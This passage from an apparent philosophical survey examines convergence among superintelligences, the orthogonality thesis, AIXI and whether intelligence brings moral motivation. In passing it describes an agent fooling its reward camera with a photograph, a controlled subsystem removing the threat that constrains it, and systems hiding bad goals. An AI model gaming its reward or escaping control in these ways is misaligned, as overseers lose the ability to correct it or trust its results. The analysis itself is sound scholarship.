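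No real machine could carry out Solomonoff's method exactly, because there is no general way to compute the sum. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, presents a proof, based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that for every predictor a computer can run, there is a sequence that follows a definite rule but that the predictor will never learn. The proof constructs this sequence by calculating the predictor's forecast at each step and choosing as the next digit one to which it gives a probability of 50 per cent or less. Another program could predict the sequence perfectly. Neth adds that computable approximations to Solomonoff's method don't always converge with each other, so two superintelligences could both be excellent approximations and still disagree about some patterns forever. But the sequence in the proof is designed to defeat one predictor, and we have no reason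 to think that nature produces sequences this way.

### What could settle a question

Mathematicians can settle a question with a proof. David Hilbert listed 23 major problems in 1900, and Chalmers (2014), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, counts about ten as clearly solved and seven as partly solved. A proof that took a genius to find may be easy for others to check, so minds of very different ability can agree on it. But a proof only shows what follows from the axioms, and they may still disagree about which axioms to adopt. Hilbert's first problem is whether there is a size of infinity between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms can neither prove nor refute that there is one. A superintelligence would accept their result, but it might or might not add an axiom that decides the question.

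In the testable sciences, rival theories make different predictions, as in Ana and Ben's original case. We can expect a superintelligence to accept that the Earth orbits the Sun, and to agree with other superintelligences about many things that scientists are still investigating. But it can't recover evidence that no longer exists. What Julius Caesar ate for breakfast on his tenth birthday is a factual question, but probably no surviving evidence makes one answer much more likely than another.

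Other questions require only calculation, not evidence. The rules of chess already determine whether White can always win with perfect play, but nobody has worked through enough of the possible games to find out. For the simpler game of draughts, a team of computer scientists announced in 2007 that perfect play leads to a draw. The convergence theorems leave out this kind of ignorance because they assume that agents already know every logical consequence of their beliefs. Faster thinking helps most with such questions. Two machines that finished the chess calculation would agree whatever their priors, though some calculations are too long for any machine that could fit in the observable universe.

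On some other questions, all the available evidence may be neutral. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality. In Bohmian mechanics, particles always have definite positions and only one result occurs. In their standard forms, the two give the same predictions for experiments, so the ratio in Bayes' rule is 1. But some theories in which quantum states physically collapse predict tiny departures from standard quantum mechanics, and physicists are testing these predictions.

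Religious claims also vary in how easily they can be tested. Someone who believes that God reliably heals people who are prayed for is making a prediction that doctors can check. The belief that God created the universe and never intervenes is harder to test. Some theists reply that a universe suitable for life is evidence for God, since God would be likely to create one. An atheist can answer that we have no idea what a God would be likely to create. They disagree about the probabilities to use in Bayes' rule, much as Ana and Ben did about the newspaper, but here there is no record to check.

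Newcomb's problem, discussed earlier, is another example, since both sides already agree that people who take one box usually leave with more money.

When the evidence is neutral, people often appeal to simplicity. Many-worlds has fewer equations than Bohmian mechanics but far more branches of reality. Whether that makes it simpler depends on whether we count equations or branches, which is the problem of the description language again.

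### Why philosophers have not converged

Chalmers argues that philosophers have converged on the truth about their big questions, such as how the mind relates to the body, far less than mathematicians and natural scientists have on theirs. He contrasts Hilbert's list with the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of Russell's problems, and they have come close on almost none. The comparison is a little unfair, since Hilbert looked for problems he thought mathematicians could solve, while Russell was introducing beginners to puzzles that had already lasted for centuries. But the difference in agreement is large, and few philosophers would deny it.

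Chalmers's immediate explanation is that arguments for strong philosophical conclusions nearly always have a premise that opponents can reject without giving up much. For example, one can argue that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would not allow so much suffering. A theist can respond by denying that God is all-powerful. The argument has then ruled out one version of theism but not others. Philosophers learn a great deal this way about what each view commits them to, but they end up with what Chalmers calls "sophisticated disagreement".

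Chalmers considers seven deeper explanations for the lack of agreement in philosophy. Questions may leave philosophy as soon as someone finds a way to answer them, as happened when physics became a separate subject. There may be no objective truth to find, or people may be using the same words in different senses. The questions may be too far from any data. Careers and personal loyalties may get in the way, human minds may have some relevant flaw, or evolution may never have favoured philosophical ability. Chalmers thinks all of these may be partly correct, but that even together they don't explain what is special about philosophical questions.

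These explanations lead to different expectations about a superintelligence. If philosophers disagree mainly because of careers and loyalties, a machine without either might settle the questions quickly. If the questions have no true answers, no amount of intelligence will settle them by finding one. Chalmers also observes that the most capable philosophers seem to disagree about as much as the others do. This is only an impression, but it suggests that a modest increase in ability wouldn't be enough to bring agreement.

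Chalmers is optimistic in principle. He has argued elsewhere that someone who knew all the fundamental empirical facts and reasoned ideally could work out every other truth, including the philosophical ones. If so, questions such as the choice of a decision theory only look neutral to us because we reason badly. He accepts that people can reject this thesis. Even if it is true, a superintelligence could reason far better than we do and still fall well short of the ideal.

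### Minds that might find philosophy easy

McGinn (1993), in *Problems in Philosophy*, holds that human minds are the wrong kind of mind for philosophy. He calls a question a "problem" for a kind of creature if the creature can in principle answer it, and a "mystery" if it has a natural answer that the creature can't reach. A mystery for us could therefore be a problem for another kind of creature.

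McGinn imagines intelligent creatures who cannot form the idea of a gap inside an object. They know that people can cut and compress solid things, and they wonder how this is possible. The explanation, that objects consist of atoms with space between them, is easy for us to understand, but to these creatures the question looks like a deep philosophical puzzle. They can't even consider atomic theory, so no amount of evidence would lead them to it.

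In the same way, McGinn suggests, other beings might struggle with physics but find our hardest philosophical questions elementary, and even regard the answers as rather trivial. His main evidence is the lack of progress so far, which he expects to continue. If philosophers were still having the same disputes in a million years, he argues, we would naturally conclude that human minds aren't suited to settling them.

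But we would also expect a million years of disagreement if the evidence were neutral or the questions were confused, so the disagreement alone can't show that McGinn is right. He also relies on the idea that the mind is a set of specialised tools, none of which fits philosophy. Pérez finds this part of his case inconclusive. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen argues that if answering these questions takes a certain level of intelligence, humans are probably below it, because their record suggests that they aren't far above it and it would be a coincidence if they were only just at it. Chalmers replies that humans do seem only just able to answer a vast range of scientific and mathematical questions, so the coincidence may be real.

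McGinn doesn't think any such limit applies to all minds. In a later essay, *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, he attributes human limits to biological economy. Evolution doesn't provide knowledge that an animal can do without. A company that builds a machine works under different constraints and could give it abilities that were useless to our ancestors, although the company's methods might leave the machine with limits of its own. Chalmers makes a related suggestion that, if McGinn and van Inwagen are right, we could build artificial beings more intelligent than ourselves, which could build still more intelligent ones, until some of them could answer the questions.

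Vlerick and Boudry argue in *Psychological closure does not entail cognitive closure* (2017) that McGinn confuses two kinds of understanding. We may be able to represent the correct answer to a question without being able to grasp it psychologically. Similarly, physicists calculate correctly with quantum mechanics but can't picture what the equations describe. A superintelligence might therefore give us a solution to the mind-body problem that we could write down and partly check, even if it never felt like an explanation.

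### Questions a superintelligence might drop

A better mind could also conclude that a question was confused. Newton would have thought there must be a fact about whether any two distant events happened at the same time. According to Einstein's theory of relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about this, and none is more correct than the others. Physicists have stopped asking which events are truly simultaneous, because they know why the question seemed to have an answer: at everyday speeds, the disagreements are too small to notice.

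The same may be true of some philosophical questions. Chalmers thinks that much of the debate about free will is partly verbal, because people use "free" in different senses. Likewise, a superintelligence might replace the question of what is rational in Newcomb's problem with two others: which kind of person tends to leave with more money, and which act causes you to have more, given what is already in the box. Both sides already agree on those answers, so the superintelligence might see nothing left to ask, though a decision theorist would object that you still have to choose whether to take one box or both.

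Philosophers have been too quick to drop questions before. The logical positivists of the 1920s and 1930s dismissed most traditional metaphysics as meaningless, but later philosophers largely rejected their test of meaning and returned to the questions. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) describes a more recent response to the lack of consensus, in which some philosophers say their questions don't have true or false answers. Lack of consensus is weak evidence for that, since McGinn's creatures would fail to agree about compression even though their question has a true answer. Chalmers also notes that anyone who denies there are moral truths still has to explain why philosophers can't agree about that denial.

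A superintelligence might also ignore a question only because the answer wouldn't help it achieve anything, which wouldn't be evidence that the question was confused. If it had good reason to dismiss a question as confused, we should expect it to explain the mistake, as relativity explained the mistake of treating simultaneity as absolute.

In principle, comparing several superintelligences would help us distinguish these possibilities. If systems with very different designs and priors independently reached the same answer to the mind-body problem, that would suggest the question was a mystery only for humans. If they independently found the same confusion in the question, we would have reason to drop it. If they shared all their evidence and arguments but still disagreed, the evidence would probably not favor any one of their answers. Agreement among systems with similar training, like agreement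 among copies of a single model, would be much weaker evidence.

### Answers that nobody has proposed

A superintelligence might settle an old dispute with an answer that neither side had proposed, as happened in the dispute over the age of the Sun. In the late nineteenth century Lord Kelvin, one of the best physicists of his time, calculated that the Sun could have been shining for only tens of millions of years. He assumed that its heat came from its own gravitational contraction, the best explanation then available. Many geologists thought that the Earth was much older than that, but they couldn't say what else might keep the Sun hot. The Sun is about 4.6 billion years old and is powered by nuclear fusion, which nobody had proposed because nobody yet knew that atoms had nuclei.

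A poll of the leading physicists of 1890 would have shown no support for the correct explanation of the sun's heat, even if their votes had been weighted by intelligence. Once they understood the nucleus, however, physicists agreed on fusion fairly quickly on the evidence. The same could happen with questions that now divide the ablest people. The 2009 survey of philosophers, an earlier version of the one described above, offered two to four named answers to each question, plus "other". If a superintelligence finds the true answer to one of these questions, it may belong under "other" and be one that no leading human thinker has yet proposed.

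## Can any final goal be combined with high intelligence?

Evidence can lead capable minds to agree on what powers the Sun, but it is harder to see what could lead them to agree on what to pursue. Bostrom argues that intelligence alone would not. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. In 2012 he described the two as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and motivation on the other, at right angles, where each point stands for an agent that could logically exist. The graph has a point for a brilliant agent that only wants to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and a point for one that wants to cure malaria.

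Bostrom's words "more or less" allow exceptions, and "in principle" leaves open how widely the claim applies. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong version, in which almost any goal is compatible with any level of intelligence in every environment, from a weak version, in which this is true in some environment. Suppose a government inspects every new machine and destroys those whose goal is to make paperclips before they become very intelligent. No highly intelligent paperclip maximiser would exist in that country, which counts against the strong version, but one could still exist somewhere else. Bostrom's wording fits the weak version better.

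### Hume on reason and desire

*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) connects Bostrom's thesis with the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". According to Hume, a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire. Someone who believes it is raining will take an umbrella if they want to stay dry, but may leave it at home if they enjoy getting wet. Reason doesn't determine which of these they prefer. Hume even wrote that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched does not go against reason.

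If Hume was right, an agent could believe that certain things are good and still not be moved to pursue them. This gives Bostrom an answer to the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to hold such beliefs and act on them. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) concludes that an AI system would use its intelligence to achieve its goals rather than decide that they were pointless.

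Philosophers still disagree about Hume's theory, so Bostrom describes three ways his own thesis could hold without it. First, even if beliefs can motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire could outweigh them. A smoker who believes she ought to stop may be somewhat motivated by that belief and still light another cigarette. Second, an extremely intelligent agent might never acquire the motivating beliefs because it lacks some faculty that people need to grasp moral facts. Third, someone might be able to build a mind that pursues any given goal but is so alien that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs or desires.

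The smoker's case is familiar, but a critic could say that moral beliefs lose to desires only in people who are not fully rational. The appeal to missing beliefs is harder to defend for a superintelligence, which would have to miss something about morality that humans can grasp. The alien mind supports Bostrom's thesis only if someone could build it to pursue any goal, which is the point in dispute. Bostrom has therefore not proved his thesis, though he has shown that it doesn't depend on Hume.

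*Unsocial Intelligence* also suggests a broader definition of intelligence that would include judging which goals are worth pursuing. *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, replies to such proposals that a machine able to surround a star with solar collectors would be just as powerful if we didn't call it "intelligent".

### An agent that accepts any goal

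Armstrong sets these philosophical disputes aside and asks which minds could exist. He only has to consider highly intelligent agents, because any agent can be made less intelligent. He begins with AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000.

At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. It doesn't know what kind of world it is in. It therefore considers every computer program that could have produced its observations and rewards so far, and gives shorter programs more weight, as in Solomonoff induction. It then rates each policy, a rule that fixes what to do after every possible observation:

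value(policy) = Σ 2^(−length of program) × (total reward the program predicts under that policy)

Suppose only two programs still fit what AIXI has observed, one 10 binary digits long and the other 12. The shorter one has four times the weight, so AIXI treats it as 80 per cent likely. A cautious policy would earn a reward of 5 if the shorter program is correct and nothing otherwise, for an average of 4. A bold policy would earn 1 if the shorter program is correct and 20 if the longer one is, for an average of 4.8, so AIXI follows the bold policy.

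AIXI does the same calculation with the same programs whatever the reward is for. If engineers send it a reward whenever a camera counts a new paperclip, it will try to raise that count, and if they reward each new tree instead, it will try to raise the number of trees counted. Armstrong concludes that in theory any measurable goal can be combined with the highest intelligence, because he regards AIXI as the best possible reward maximiser. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) similarly places "Universal AI", the theory to which AIXI belongs, at the far end of the scale of machine intelligence.

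"Best" here means best on average over all the worlds AIXI considers, weighted by its own prior. With an unlucky choice of programming language, AIXI could start out nearly certain that any departure from some foolish routine leads to disaster, and so never learn that this is false. This barely weakens Armstrong's argument, because the problem doesn't depend on the goal.

A more serious problem is that AIXI maximises the reward signal rather than what the engineers wanted to measure. If AIXI could get more reward by fooling the camera with a photograph of paperclips, it would do so. Arbital similarly argues that it would be hard to make AIXI-tl, a version with limited computing time, care about creating diamonds in the world instead of about its own sense data.

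In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) partly remove this limit. Their version of AIXI can have any continuous utility function over its whole history of actions and observations, and they prove that a best policy always exists. "Continuous" means roughly that events in the very distant future make very little difference to the total utility. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. For example, suppose an agent can press a button once, and gets a utility of 1 − 1/n if it presses on day n and 0 if it never does. Then no day is the best one to press, because the agent would always get more by waiting another day, but it gets 0 if it waits forever.

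Even in this version, the utility depends on what the agent does and observes. The agent could care about diamonds it will never see only if someone gave it a rule for inferring their existence from its observations. AIXI therefore supports the thesis for a very large class of goals, but it does not straightforwardly support it for goals about the world itself, which are the ones people usually have in mind.

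### From an ideal agent to a real one

Nobody could build AIXI, because no computer can carry out its calculation exactly. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes it as more a formal definition than an algorithm. Armstrong therefore adds a thought experiment about an agent like AIXI, with unlimited resources and some goal G. The agent has to design an AI that could exist in our universe and would achieve G, and it would use its vast intelligence to find the most effective design. Although the agent itself is impossible, the machine it designs is possible by definition, so a highly intelligent machine with goal G could exist.

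The thought experiment assumes that no fact about computation prevents limited machines from being both intelligent and devoted to G. If such a fact existed, the designer would fail, just as a mathematician with unlimited ability would fail to find a whole number between 2 and 3. The designer would still find the best possible machine with goal G, but that machine might be poor.

Armstrong tries to make that assumption plausible by listing what anyone who rejects it must believe. They must believe that, for at least one goal G, no efficient real-world algorithm could have that goal, and the unlimited designer would fail to produce one. They must also believe that a highly motivated human society would fail to produce one, even with huge resources and a million years, and that no pattern of rewards or course of evolution could do it either. Finally, they must believe that no human society,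 however rich, and no alien society could achieve G, even if it badly wanted to. Armstrong calls these claims extraordinarily strong.

The claims on this list are less independent than its length suggests. Armstrong himself says they all follow from the claim that no efficient algorithm could have goal G. Someone with a good reason to believe that would readily accept that a million years of engineering would fail too. The claim about human societies is more useful because we have evidence against it. Armstrong suggests that a threat could provide the motivation. If a powerful being threatened to destroy humanity unless we covered the Moon with paperclips, we would presumably start work, and it is hard to see why we would fail. But we would be doing it to survive, so the example shows that intelligent beings can pursue G as a means, not that a mind could want G for its own sake.

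Real machines also differ from AIXI in how they get their goals. AIXI's reward can be changed without affecting its knowledge or planning. *Orthogonality is expensive* points out that many machine-learning systems have no separate reward component that can be swapped in this way. Planning every action from a complete model of the world takes a great deal of computing power, so engineers often train a system to go straight from what it observes to an action. What such a system learns depends on what it was rewarded for. A robot rewarded only for fetching cups may learn where people leave cups and nothing about books. If engineers start rewarding it for fetching books, it will have to learn much of the job again, whereas AIXI would keep everything it had learned.

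This is a good reason to doubt that we could give a finished system a new goal and expect it to be just as capable, but a weaker reason to doubt Bostrom's thesis. *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes the claim that a system can switch between goals while it runs from the claim that a system could be designed for any goal, and disputes only the first. Engineers who wanted a robot to fetch books could train another one from scratch.

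Trained systems pose a further difficulty because we know only what we rewarded, whereas AIXI's definition includes what it maximises. Suppose a program earns rewards by opening chests, and needs keys to open them. It may learn to collect keys for their own sake and keep collecting them when there are no chests left. Some goals that fit easily into AIXI might therefore have no training method that reliably produces them. Armstrong says that his arguments make the thesis more likely for machines that people could build, but don't prove it.

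### The range of human motives

Armstrong's argument about human-level AI starts from the goals that people already have. Our species includes religious saints, serial killers, firefighters, conceptual artists and people who have eaten parts of their own bodies. He argues that we could give an AI any goal that even one person has had, most obviously by copying that person's brain in software. We should therefore expect the possible goals of AIs to range at least as widely as those of humans.

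Human goals vary widely, but people have their strange goals alongside ordinary ones. A devoted stamp collector also wants food, sleep and friends, so she isn't an example of a mind that wants only stamps. Armstrong proposes going further by copying the mind of a charity worker who is obsessed with saving lives in countries she never visits, then replacing "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips" in the copy. He admits this is more speculative. It also leaves open whether the new goal would survive if the copy became far more intelligent.

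Armstrong extends the range of possible goals by considering what people do under threat. With a gun to their heads, many people would do almost anything, and attend to every detail, although all they want is not to be shot. He suggests a program with two parts that works the same way. A simple part would measure progress towards goal G and threaten to erase a clever part, which wanted only to survive. The whole program would then work towards G. This seems plausible at the human level, but the design becomes less reliable as the clever part becomes more intelligent. A superintelligent one would look for a way to remove the threat, and if it succeeded it would have no more reason to pursue G.

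Armstrong's argument from oracles holds up better for superintelligence. Armstrong's oracle is a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would happen if someone took a certain action. We could connect one to a human-level AI with goal G. The oracle would have to suggest actions as well as predict their effects, since a human-level AI might never think of the best ones. The AI would then choose whichever action was best for G, so the two together would act like a superintelligence with goal G. Anyone who rejects this argument has to claim either that nobody could build an oracle or that an oracle could answer questions about some goals but not others. The second claim would be odd, because it could mean that a machine can predict the effects of a new vaccine but not those of a new paperclip factory.

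These arguments are strongest against what Armstrong calls convergence, the view that all superintelligences designed by humans would have one of a small set of goals. For convergence to be true, every designer who tried to build in some other goal would have to fail. He accepts that his case is weaker against incompleteness, the view that no superintelligence we designed could have goals from certain large categories. Incompleteness is a much more modest claim, but if true, it would still make the orthogonality thesis false for the machines we could build.

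### Working for pay

Arbital offers a simpler argument. Suppose that aliens credibly promised us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we made. We could work out how to make a lot of them without special difficulty. We would ask how many paperclips each policy would produce and look for one that would produce many, and we would still grow food in the meantime. A mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could ask the same questions and find the same answers. It would not need to believe that paperclips are good, because these are questions of fact.

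Even if a brilliant mind could have any goal, it doesn't follow that it could have any belief. Believing that 2 + 2 = 5 would get in the way of whatever the mind was trying to do. An engineer who relied on it would order the wrong number of bolts, whatever she was building. Wanting paperclips doesn't cause mistakes of this kind, but some preferences do. An agent that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea might pay a penny for each swap and keep swapping until it had no money left. A commenter on the article gives circular preferences as an example of what a careless appeal to the huge number of possible minds would allow.

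People who make paperclips for money also bring curiosity and other habits that they acquired for different reasons, and these may help them discover better methods. A paperclip maximiser would lack these habits and would do research only because it had worked out that research was useful. Arbital replies that if we can see that curiosity is useful, a mind at least as intelligent as ours can see it too.

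Arbital also defends a stronger claim than Bostrom's, that a mind with a given goal needs no extra complexity or inefficiency beyond the difficulty of the goal itself. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* disputes a similar claim. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist, but argues that such a mind would probably lose to its competitors. As it learned more physics, it would have to keep working out what counted as a paperclip in its new description of the world, while a rival that valued intelligence for its own sake would not have to do this.

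Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* suggests that adding one more goal at the top of a chain of goals should take an agent little extra thinking. To make as many paperclips as possible, an agent needs matter from other planets. To get that matter it needs space probes, to build the probes it needs titanium, and to move the titanium it has to lay rails. An agent that wanted to hoard matter for its own sake would need the same probes and rails, and almost all the thinking goes into those.

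The AI researcher Paul Christiano is less sure. In comments on Arbital's main article, he says that the only robust argument for orthogonality concerns agents with unlimited resources and doesn't show that limited agents could pursue every goal equally efficiently. A complex goal might take up more of a system's memory and internal communication than a simple one. He therefore thinks human values are more likely than paperclips to be the goal that an efficient machine can't have. He also estimates that in a race between two projects whose productivity typically varies by a factor of two, a project with a 5 per cent handicap would still win about 48 per cent of the time. Nobody has measured the handicap for any goal, so Arbital's stronger claim remains much less certain than Bostrom's.

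### Goals that do not fit

Armstrong says the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent that wanted to be much less intelligent might start out brilliant but would not stay that way for long. One that wanted to impress people who admired stupidity would have a similar problem.

A more unusual example uses Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of rules for proving theorems of arithmetic, if it is strong enough, leaves some true statement unproved. Armstrong imagines an agent that wants to prove the statement that the more intelligent being it could become would be unable to prove. Each time the agent became more intelligent, the goal would refer to a still more intelligent being, so the agent could never achieve it.

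Other goals are too complex to hold or to check. An agent could not function if it needed five planets' worth of material to store its goal, or took 20 years each time it checked what the goal was. In a mathematical sense, most goals are impossible to store. With 300 on/off switches, for example, a goal that gave every possible arrangement its own arbitrary utility would need a list of about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But a goal such as "turn on as many switches as possible" fits into one sentence, and so does nearly every goal that people discuss in this debate.

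Low intelligence also limits the goals a system can have. Bostrom notes that a very unintelligent system might lack the memory for a complicated set of motives. But high intelligence can be combined even with a goal that nobody can achieve. An agent could want to disprove a basic law of logic and work at it with great ingenuity, although it would never succeed.

### Possible, easy to build or likely

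Bostrom explains in a footnote that his thesis is about which goals a superintelligence could have, and doesn't imply that any particular goal, including respect for humans, would be easy to give it in practice. He also thinks it would be easier to build an AI that calculates digits of pi than one with humanlike values. If so, most of the machines people actually build could have simple goals even if intelligence and goals are fully orthogonal in his sense.

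The fact that a goal is possible doesn't make it likely either. The name "orthogonality thesis" can confuse people on this point, because statisticians sometimes use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", and many of the respondents to the polls described earlier seem to have understood it that way. Arbital argues that if each possible mind is described by a million binary digits, any claim of the form "some mind has this property" has 2^1,000,000 chances to be true. That is a fair argument for possibility, but it would tell us about likelihood only if developers picked minds at random. Nearly all the patterns of dots a printer can print are meaningless speckle, but few printed pages look like that because people choose what to print. Developers also choose, though less reliably. Armstrong warns that they may succeed in giving a system a goal and realise only later that it wasn't what they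 wanted.

The orthogonality thesis defeats the claim that intelligence guarantees good values, and this can change a forecast. Suppose you think there is a 30 per cent chance that such a guarantee exists, and a 60 per cent chance that a superintelligence would have good values without one. Your overall probability of good values is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 72 per cent. If Bostrom and Armstrong convince you that there is no guarantee, it falls to 60 per cent. If they convince someone who also starts at 30 per cent but sees only a 5 per cent chance of good values without a guarantee, that person's probability falls from about 34 per cent to 5 per cent. You both now accept the thesis, but it gives you no way to determine whether 60 or 5 per cent is closer to the truth.

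To settle that, they would need evidence about how people build and train AI systems. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) uses such evidence to argue that the danger is smaller than many people fear. Language models show a good understanding of morality, and the known cases in which a system learned the wrong goal are mild and often involve very simple programs. The paper also acknowledges that a system with bad goals might have a reason to hide them, so the known cases could be milder than the unknown ones.

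## Would a superintelligence discover moral truths and act on them?

A brilliant machine that wants only paperclips seems possible, but it might not stay that way. It could start with that goal and drop it after learning that paperclips are not worth pursuing. The argument that this would happen has four premises:

1. There are moral truths, which hold whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them.
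3. An agent that discovers what it ought to do has some motivation to do it.
4. That motivation outweighs the agent's other goals.

If all four are true, any sufficiently intelligent agent will act morally in the end, whatever it wanted at first. Häggström calls a similar combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that it holds, but accepts that if it did, most of his own reasoning about paperclip maximisers would fail.

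One defender of the argument imagines an agent 100,000 times smarter than von Neumann. Since this agent would reason well about everything else, the defender thinks it would be strange if it never noticed that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. We can imagine a brilliant machine that never notices this, but the defender compares it to a machine that is brilliant at everything except biology and rejects evolution, which we can also imagine but nobody expects to build.

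But the argument needs every premise. Someone who thinks each is 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, should be only about 41 per cent confident in the conclusion.

### Is there anything to discover?

Anti-realists reject the first premise. Twentieth-century emotivists such as A. J. Ayer and Charles Stevenson held that a moral statement expresses the speaker's attitude and invites others to share it, so it can't be true or false. If they were right, a superintelligence could learn everything about human moral attitudes without having to adopt any of them.

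Most philosophers in the survey described earlier favour moral realism, but Häggström is highly sceptical of it. Müller and Cannon think such scepticism puts people who warn about AI in an awkward position. Without moral truths, they suggest, one person can call human extinction a risk, another can call it a good outcome, and the two can't even discuss who is right. Häggström calls this a straw man. He argues about ethics almost daily without being a realist, and he cites the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who rejects the realists' theory but is just as certain as they are that stomping on babies is wrong. Häggström's reply works for arguments between people, who usually share some values, but it gives less reason to think we could persuade a machine that shares none of them.

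The defender quoted above puts the probability of realism at 85 per cent and then raises it to 92.5 per cent with a wager. The wager is that if realism is false, nothing matters, so we may as well act as if it were true. Even if this is good advice, it doesn't make realism more probable, so it doesn't make a machine more likely to discover moral truths.

### Would intelligence be enough to find it?

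Moral truths, if there are any, can't be observed directly, but neither can mathematical ones. A machine that took over the world would have to know calculus, and it would surely understand that no bachelor is married. People who think a superintelligence would discover moral truths argue that if it could discover abstract truths like these, it might discover moral ones too. Human history offers some support. Evolution shaped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, yet their descendants used the general reasoning ability they inherited to criticise slavery and cruelty to animals.

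The comparison with mathematics leaves out a difference in how mistakes show up. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips will make fewer of them if it gets its sums wrong, and it can learn from this that it has made a mistake. Mistaken moral views would not reduce its output, so it would have to find the error by reflection alone, which starts from what it already believes.

A critic of the argument compares possible beliefs to a spider's web with many centres, each a set of beliefs that fit together perfectly. Reasoning moves us along a strand towards the nearest centre. If only one centre contains the moral truth, and we can't tell which, most starting points will lead to a different one. The defender replies that reasoning can also help us grasp new truths, as well as make our existing beliefs more consistent. They disagree about what reasoning is, and the lack of agreement among philosophers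 doesn't clearly favour either of them.

The philosopher Peter Railton gives a different reason to expect intelligence and moral ability to develop together. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* describes Railton's hypothesis that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations depend on each other. Railton points to psychopaths, who have certain cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. If he is right, engineers could not easily remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its general intelligence. But psychopaths have human brains, and abilities that share machinery in a human brain may not share it in every possible mind. Railton doesn't claim that a superintelligence would have to be moral.

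A machine without feelings might also fail to understand why pain is bad, even if it learned that people avoid it. One suggestion, in a work published by Oxford University Press, is that a superintelligence could be reliably good to creatures like us only if it knew from the inside what it is like to suffer or to have one's plans fail. A machine that lacked this understanding might try to acquire it if it suspected that the understanding mattered, but a machine that cared only about paperclips would need some reason to make the effort.

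### Would the knowledge move it?

Suppose a superintelligence discovers that killing people is wrong. On a Humean view, the discovery changes what the machine does only if it already has a desire that the discovery bears on. On a Kantian view, some ends are more rational than others, and a fully rational agent would be moral. If the Kantian view is right and intelligence also brings rationality, rapid growth in machine intelligence could bring rapid growth in morality. Designers would then find it harder to control the values of later systems, which might reject the values they were given as irrational, but those systems might have better values than their designers.

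A system could become far better at planning without becoming more rational in Kant's sense, which may already include morality.

Motivational internalism is the view that moral judgement necessarily brings motivation. In the strong version that Dung considers, anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something must have some motivation to do it. Externalists disagree, because they think people can know what is right and not care.

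The argument needs both realism and internalism. Dung reports that in the 2020 survey, 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, favoured realism, but 41 per cent favoured internalism and 45 per cent externalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. The true share is probably lower, since Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to be externalists. A realist can therefore easily reject the argument.

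Many internalists also accept only a conditional version, on which moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. But Dung grants the strong version and argues that even this doesn't show that a superintelligence would act on moral truths. His example is the amoralist, someone who understands moral theory well, gives other people excellent advice and perhaps teaches ethics, but is completely unmoved by any of it. Strong internalists usually accept that such people could exist, but say that when an amoralist calls stealing wrong, he isn't making a genuine moral judgement. He may only mean that other people call it wrong.

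Internalism is therefore a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, and we can't use it to predict what a machine will do. If I define a "true fan" as someone who attends every match, it follows that every true fan will be at the next match, but the definition doesn't make anyone attend. Similarly, if a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, a strong internalist can conclude that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, a conclusion Dung calls "not comforting."

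A realist could answer that a machine unmoved by moral truths would lack an important piece of knowledge, which would be surprising in a superintelligence. The disagreement then returns to whether intelligence finds moral truths. If really knowing that killing is wrong includes caring about it, a machine could pass every ethics exam and predict every human moral reaction without having that knowledge, and no failure in its predictions or plans would reveal the gap.

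Müller and Cannon doubt that moral insight is possible without motivation. They also ask whether a superintelligence could lack motivation altogether, and whether it would be dangerous if it did. These two questions seem irrelevant, because a paperclip maximiser has plenty of motivation and lacks only a motive to be moral.

### Would the moral motive win?

Even a machine that cared about morality might care too little. Suppose it treats avoiding one killing as worth 1,000 paperclips. It would not kill a person for the iron in their body, which would make only a handful of paperclips. But it would kill all eight billion people if they stood in the way of a plan to make 10¹⁷ paperclips, because sparing them would be worth only 8 × 10¹² paperclips to it. Strong internalism, as Dung defines it, is compatible with this result because it requires only some motivation to act morally.

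The argument's defender replies that a fully rational machine, unlike the smoker in the previous section, would not suffer from weakness of will. But the smoker acts against her own judgement of what would be best overall, whereas the machine in the example does what its own weighing of the options recommends. To call the machine irrational, we would have to make a much stronger claim than internalism, namely that moral reasons deserve more weight than the machine gives them and that a rational agent must give them that weight.

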